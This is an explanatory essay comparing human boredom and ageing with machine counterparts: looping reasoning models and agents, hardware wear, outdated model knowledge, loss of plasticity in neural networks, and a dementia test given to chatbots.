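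The best explanation seems to be novelty. *Novelty is not surprise* found that people searching for a reward prefer places they have rarely visited, even when they know exactly how to get there. The random region had fifty images, so each one stayed fairly unfamiliar for a long time. Students may have been quick to leave Geana and colleagues' random games because those games offered only more numbers and no hidden prize.

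Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain the overuse of social media, though they did not test this. Like a noisy television, a feed supplies endless novelty, but it also contains some real information, and the company that runs it selects posts to hold the user's attention. Even an agent rewarded for learning progress might stay on the feed if every post taught it something trivial.

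Slot machines are a weaker parallel. The curiosity bonus is positive whether a surprise is good or bad, so a curious agent would be rewarded even for an unexpected loss. In ordinary reward learning, though, a gambler's loss of money lowers the value of playing. Unpredictability may add to the attraction of a slot machine, but the television experiment cannot explain why people keep paying to play.

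### Reasoning in circles

Language models can get stuck without a curiosity bonus. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next token, one model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37 per cent. Most models looped more often on harder problems.

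They reproduced the failure in a small network that had to find its way to a goal. Five paths led onwards from a junction, and only one reached the goal. In the training examples, the traveller took the right path 70 per cent of the time and returned to the start 30 per cent of the time. A network that can't distinguish the right path from the others splits the 70 per cent evenly among all five, giving each 14 per cent. Returning to the start then becomes the most probable single action, and a network that always takes the most probable action will repeat it indefinitely.

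The trained network did loop in this way and reached the goal in only 5 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent expected from picking a path at random. When the examples also included some exploration and the temperature was 1, it succeeded in 72 per cent, but its routes were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Raising the temperature therefore helps a model escape a loop, but the model does not learn from this which step to take. In a related task, Pipis and colleagues removed the loops altogether by training on examples that favoured paths the traveller had not yet tried.

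As a model repeats a passage, it also assigns a higher probability to continuing it, much as earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Loop rates ranged from 4.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning to 62 per cent for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. These rates are a poor guide to how often current chatbots get stuck, because the commercial models almost never looped on ordinary mathematics problems and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

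Verbal loops typically began when a model could not solve a problem but did not give up. Its ideas started to repeat before its words did. In two models that Duan and colleagues examined, a simple program could use internal activity to distinguish loops from normal reasoning more than 99 per cent of the time. This difference could have served as a signal to stop, but the models kept going. Duan and colleagues also used the changes that precede a loop to predict it.

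### Agents that repeat their actions

An agent can also repeat an action and get the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the search returned the same server every time.

A run counted as looping if it contained even one repeated call with an identical result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of its runs when it could read its full history, and in 57.3 per cent when it had to replace older parts with summaries. Forgetting explains part of this, since the agent repeated its latest call 49 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted the record of it, compared with 3 per cent when the record was there. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its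 context.

Stronger models also failed more often in runs where they looped. When it used summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 per cent of its looping runs and 12 per cent of the others. But hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, and some repetition is harmless. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps in 159 of 334 tasks and still completed 24 of those 159. The article therefore treats repetition as a signal to call for help. *TIDE* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts only cycles an agent repeats immediately without making progress.

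The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of turns. Common toolkits for building agents provide one, but developers can leave it out or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, in 47 projects, that could let an agent run without an effective limit. A turn limit is also crude, because it stops agents that are about to finish as well as those that are stuck. Some software instead checks whether the same action has produced the same result several times in a row.

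Chen and colleagues tried blocking repeated calls and returning the earlier result, but the agent still attempted them in 71 per cent of tasks, about as often as before. Training worked better: they paired each repeated call with the next different action the agent had taken in the same run, and trained the model to prefer that action. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, and the model took about a third as many steps per task.

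The smaller model's success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Ending a useless activity saves time, but a weak agent may not have a better action to try next. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate, however, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

### Steady attention and a reason to stop

A machine that doesn't get bored can do work that people do badly. It would have taken every point in the games that the students in Geana and colleagues' study abandoned. A program can check its ten-thousandth invoice as carefully as its first, provided it starts each invoice with an empty context.

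Boredom can be a poor guide to what dull work is worth. Suppose a guard watches a building for 720 hours, or one month, and expects one break-in, which is worth 7,200 units to catch. Each hour of watching is worth 10 units on average, although nearly all of them bring nothing. A guard who judges the job by the last few hours will see no return and leave on the first evening.

But if the camera freezes on a picture of an empty corridor, a program with no measure of its own progress may keep monitoring that picture for a month, while a bored guard might get up and look around. Boredom does not always get people unstuck, though. People who ruminate return repeatedly to the same distressing thoughts, and Schulz and Dayan mention speculation that this involves an interaction between planning and habit.

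Whether machines escape boredom therefore depends largely on their design. Curious agents move on from what they can already predict. Most language-model agents are not built to compare their progress with what they could achieve by doing something else, so they depend on turn limits and outside checks. A designer can include this comparison in a machine that does research and leave it out of one that stands guard, whereas people cannot choose whether to make it.

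Stories of agents that seem to get bored are only anecdotes. In 2024, Anthropic said its model Claude had stopped in the middle of a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. A stray click or an unlucky choice of words could have the same result. To show boredom, researchers would need to run the same task many times and find that the agent left it more often when the task had less left to offer or when something better was available.

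## Ageing: wear, outdated knowledge and loss of the ability to learn

As people age, their bodies wear out, their knowledge becomes outdated, and they learn more slowly. These changes have different causes, so a machine could avoid one and still have the others. Schulz and Dayan listed ageing among the flaws that machines avoid, but did not distinguish between these changes.

### Worn parts and exact copies

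Computer chips wear out. Electric current slowly shifts the metal atoms in their wires, for example, until a connection fails. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while it was training the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. It attributed most of them to hardware. After each one, training resumed from the most recent copy of the weights.

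A language model's weights are numbers in a file that anyone who has it can copy to a new computer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works as well today as it did then. A person has no such copy. What someone knows exists only in the connections between their neurons, and most of those neurons have to last a lifetime.

A worn chip can corrupt a result before anyone replaces it. In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described processors that occasionally made calculation errors without warning. They found a few such processors in every several thousand machines. Some of the faults seemed to develop with age. The program was intact and ran correctly on another processor.

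Schulz and Dayan thought brains tolerate damage much better than machines. In Parkinson's disease, for example, people often notice the first problems with movement only after losing around half of the dopamine neurons in the affected region. The evidence on language models is mixed. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half the weights from very large models with little loss of accuracy, though they chose the weights carefully and adjusted the rest to compensate. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight out of billions could make a model produce nonsense, while removing thousands of other large weights did little harm. Such damage matters less than it would in a brain, because the owner can load the model's file again.

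### Programs that run too long

Engineers use the term "software ageing" for the gradual build-up of faults in a long-running program. The program may fail to release memory it has reserved, or small rounding errors may accumulate.

A fatal case occurred in 1991 at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where an American Patriot battery was defending a base against missiles. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by a stored value of one tenth that was about 0.000000095 too small. After 100 hours of continuous running, the count had reached 3.6 million, and the calculated time was wrong by about a third of a second. An incoming Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery searched the wrong part of the sky and the missile killed 28 soldiers.

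Restarting the computer would have reset the count to zero. In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues proposed restarting programs on a schedule, before they fail, and called this "rejuvenation". Because a restart removes the problem, software ageing is more like fatigue than growing old. The software that runs a chatbot can have such faults, but they don't change the model's weights.

### Falling behind the world

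The computer scientist David Parnas also used "software aging" in 1994 to describe programs that go out of date without changing, because their users' needs change. Language models age in this way because their weights stay fixed after release. If a tenth of the facts in some field change every year, a model that knew all of them when its training text ended will be right about 90 per cent of them after one year, 81 per cent after two and 59 per cent after five.

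In 2021 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models on text up to a certain date and tested them on later text. The later the text was, the worse the models predicted it, and making them larger did not solve the problem. Hui Dai and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline with questions generated from each day's news between 2020 and 2024. Over the period, accuracy fell by roughly a fifth on true-or-false questions and by a tenth on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant news articles could raise their accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time.

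A model's knowledge can also be more outdated than its official training cutoff suggests. Bowen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 2, whose training text ran into 2022, mostly answered questions about changing facts as if it were 2019. A fact that held for years appears in far more documents than the fact that recently replaced it, so a model trained on those documents will tend to learn the old one.

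Searching the web helps a great deal. In 2023 Tu Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of questions, including many whose answers change over time and some with false premises. It got about 29 per cent right from its weights alone and about 76 per cent when the researchers added search results to the question. Most leading chatbots can now search the web, but they don't always do so or use the results well. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that four chatbots gave to questions about the news. They found serious errors of fact, including outdated information, in 20 per cent of the answers. ChatGPT, for instance, named Francis as the current pope after his death.

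Knowledge becomes outdated in both people and machines because they learn at one time and act at another, and the world changes in between. People, however, usually go on learning in the meantime. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, note that simply continuing to train a finished network on new data seldom works, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. Retraining a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars.

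### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Continued training is difficult partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Dohare and colleagues studied a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes unable to learn new material.

The researchers took 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network to tell them apart two at a time. It might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses, and so on through thousands of pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 pictures 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. The later pairs were no harder on average than the early ones, and the researchers didn't test the network on old pairs, so any fall in its scores meant that it was learning less well.

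On early pairs, the networks got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and can learn only very simple rules. Accuracy fell with every size of adjustment the researchers used in training.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old ones. At first its earlier learning helped it do better than a new network trained on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new network's.

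The most severe failure came in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm that developers also use to train chatbots on human approval. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt, although its environment never changed. A reinforcement learner can therefore lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment, because the data it learns from changes as its behaviour does.

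### Inactive units and growing weights

In these networks, more and more units became inactive. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. If a unit's total has drifted to −3 or lower for every picture, its output is always 0. A slight change to its weights might raise −3 to −2.99, but the output would still be 0. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a slight change would reduce the error, so it does not change this unit's weights, and the unit cannot recover unless its inputs change.

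The remaining units became more alike, which gave the network fewer distinct features. The weights also kept growing. Larger weights probably make a network harder to change, since an adjustment of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 per cent but a weight of 10 by only 0.1 per cent.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

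At intervals, the method resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to 0 so that the change does not disturb what the network has already learned. The reset unit would then have the lowest score, so the method exempts it from further resets for a period, such as 1,000 updates. In a layer of 512 units, the researchers reset about one unit every 200 updates.

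With this method the networks kept learning throughout the experiments, although the walking robot also needed a small penalty on large weights. That penalty alone preserved plasticity on the pairs of pictures. Several popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse. Nikishin and colleagues' resets, which stopped a network from relying too heavily on its early experience, worked on a similar principle but erased whole layers at once.

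Loss of plasticity is the closest machine parallel to ageing, because it results from the network's own history and persists after a restart. But for now the resemblance is superficial. Dead units and overly large weights cause loss of plasticity, and nobody has shown that older people learn more slowly for the same reasons. The cure for networks also works much better than anything available to people.

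### Large models

Dohare and colleagues worked with fairly small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues found a related effect in OLMo-1B, a small language model whose developers had published copies from different stages of training. After both copies received the same further training to follow instructions, the one first trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Longer training had made the model's abilities easier to disrupt. This is nearly the opposite of rigidity, but it also means that a model with more training gains less from further training.

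Large models can also lose variety in their answers during reinforcement learning. Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025) found that this happened quickly in reasoning models, and that the models' improvement levelled off as the variety ran out. A model that no longer tries different answers has little new to learn from. The levelling off could therefore come from too little exploration rather than from a network that has lost the ability to learn. Training the same model on a varied set of good answers would help to tell which.

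Neither result applies to a chatbot in use. Developers avoid loss of plasticity in released models partly by not letting them learn. *Prediction in the Aging Brain* suggests that people move some way in the same direction, shifting in later life from learning to predicting from existing knowledge, and considers whether this is a good use of limited resources. If it is, people and models may share a reason for learning less with age. A new skill is worth less to someone with little time left to use it, and a developer who expects to replace a model within a year has a similar reason not to update it.

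### Critical periods

Some abilities develop properly only if the right experience comes early. A baby born with a dense cataract in one eye needs surgery within about the first two months, or that eye may never see well. The timing is less strict for language. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues analysed a grammar test taken by about two-thirds of a million English speakers, and estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about age 17 and then declines.

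In 2019, Alessandro Achille and colleagues simulated an early cataract in a neural network by training it on blurred photographs, then switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never caught up with one trained on sharp photographs from the start, however long training continued. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm. A network can therefore have a critical period even if nothing in its design ends learning at a set point in training.

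As an animal matures, a mesh of molecules forms around certain neurons and makes their connections harder to change, which seems to end the brain's early flexibility. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved this mesh in adult rats and restored some of the flexibility that the visual system has in young animals.

By contrast, a late start did not harm language models' learning of a second language in the way it does in people. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2024) found this by training models on one language and introducing a second at different stages. They could produce something like the human pattern only by adding, partway through training, a penalty for changing the weights. This suggests that the human decline in language learning comes at least partly from a change in the brain and is not an inevitable result of having learned a first language.

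### Does knowledge slow people down?

In *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), the linguist Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued that older people score lower on tests because they have more knowledge to search through, not because of any decline. In their simulations, a program's performance changed much as people's does with age, simply because it had learned more.

Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of mind*, applied the argument to a test in which people memorise pairs of words. In one set of results, people in their twenties recalled 78 per cent of the pairs and people in their thirties 70 per cent. The drop was greatest for unrelated words such as "jury" and "eagle". Each time someone reads "jury" without "eagle", they learn a little more strongly that the words don't go together. In a simulation that used a close relative of the prediction-error rule, the link between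 the two words weakened with experience and eventually became negative.

Learning a link takes longer when it starts out negative than when it starts at zero. If each presentation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the link's strength and 1, a learner who starts at 0 needs seven presentations to pass 0.5, while one who starts at −0.3 needs ten. The second learner seems slower, although both learn at the same rate.

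If experience with the words is the cause, people with less of it should do better. Ramscar and colleagues tested native German speakers and native Chinese speakers who had learned German later, with 20 people in each group. Among those aged 38 to 53, the Chinese speakers did better on the German test overall. But they did worse on the least related pairs, where the simulation predicts that long experience does the most harm. The researchers suggest that these participants fell back on Chinese, in which the words were just as unrelated. This is possible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result. The older participants were about 44 on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about old age.

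Critics responded to the 2014 article almost at once. The Neurocritic's *Hot Topic* (2014) quotes the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, who objected that Ramscar's model left out forgetting, which would limit how much a person has to search. MindBlog's *The myth of cognitive decline with aging* (2014) accepts the argument for recalling words but not for attention and processing speed. The psychologist Denise Park told National Geographic (2014) that knowledge may well slow the system down, but that the system may also run more slowly with age.

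Recent measurements support Park's view. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* combined data on 14,389 adults followed for about eight years on average. Scores began to fall between the ages of 31 and 40, by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and fell much faster after 60. Accumulated knowledge does not easily explain this acceleration. A year adds about 5 per cent to a 20-year-old's experience but less than 1.5 per cent to a 70-year-old's, so if experience were the only cause, the decline should if anything slow with age.

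However, not every ability declines in the same way. *Age and cognitive skills* followed the same adults over time and found that literacy and numeracy fell only at later ages, and that people who used these skills did not inevitably lose them. Ramscar's account is probably right about some tests but incomplete as an explanation of ageing.

Learning more should not slow down a language model, because the network performs the same number of calculations for each word however much text it has learned from. A larger network is slower, but its designers choose its size. A sorted database slows down very little as it grows. Finding an entry by repeatedly halving the list takes about 20 steps for a million entries and about 30 for a billion.

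Ramscar's simulation, itself a small machine, does show the difficulty in linking unrelated words. A language model trained on millions of sentences that contain "jury" but not "eagle" might likewise need more training to link the two than a model trained on little text. Researchers could check this by teaching the same word pairs to copies of a model from early and late in its training. If only the unrelated pairs became harder to learn, experience would be the likely cause, but if every pair did, the network would have lost plasticity.

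### A dementia test for chatbots

In *Age against the machine*, published in a medical journal in December 2024, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to detect early dementia. (Roy Dayan, a neurologist, is not the Peter Dayan of the 2020 article.) The maximum score is 30, and a score below 26 suggests mild impairment. The researchers concluded that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tend to do worse, which seemed to show that chatbots' minds age.

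"Older" here means released earlier. GPT-4 scored one point less than its successor, GPT-4o, because it failed to copy a drawing of a cube. Gemini 1.0 scored six points less than Gemini 1.5. These are separate products, and Gemini 1.0 had never been able to do what Gemini 1.5 could. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found the same kind of improvement, from 39.3 per cent for the first Gemini to 77.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5. A low score suggests decline in a patient because most adults could once draw a clock and remember five words, but nobody had established that these chatbots ever could.

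Some of the low scores also come from applying a human test to a program. Four of the chatbots lost two points for not saying where they were. Claude, for example, replied that the answer depended on the user's location. The table shows the scores with those points restored.

| Chatbot | Score | Score with the points for location |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 27 |
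| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 16 | 18 |

Three of the five would then pass. The two versions of Gemini would still fail, mainly because neither recalled any of the five words without help. All five chatbots also had trouble drawing, and none set the hands of a clock correctly. These were real weaknesses in 2024, but not signs of age.

The article appeared in the journal's Christmas issue, which publishes light-hearted research. Dayan and colleagues wrote that they used terms such as "cognitive decline" only as metaphors, but Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) notes that many news outlets reported the findings as literal. Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* describes a letter in which Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou objected that no model had been tested more than once.

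Even a second test can mislead if the company has changed the model between tests. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues at first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 98 per cent in March to about 2 per cent in June, after OpenAI released a new version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that every number in the test was prime. The March version called nearly every number prime, whether or not it was, and the June version called nearly every number not prime, so the score fell even though the model hadn't lost an ability to recognise primes.

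To test whether a model ages, researchers would need a fixed copy of it. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* also recommends using a fixed copy, so that others can repeat such tests. If researchers gave the same copy the dementia test twice, ten years apart and under the same conditions, the clocks it drew should be no worse the second time. It might get the date wrong, but only if nobody had told it the date.
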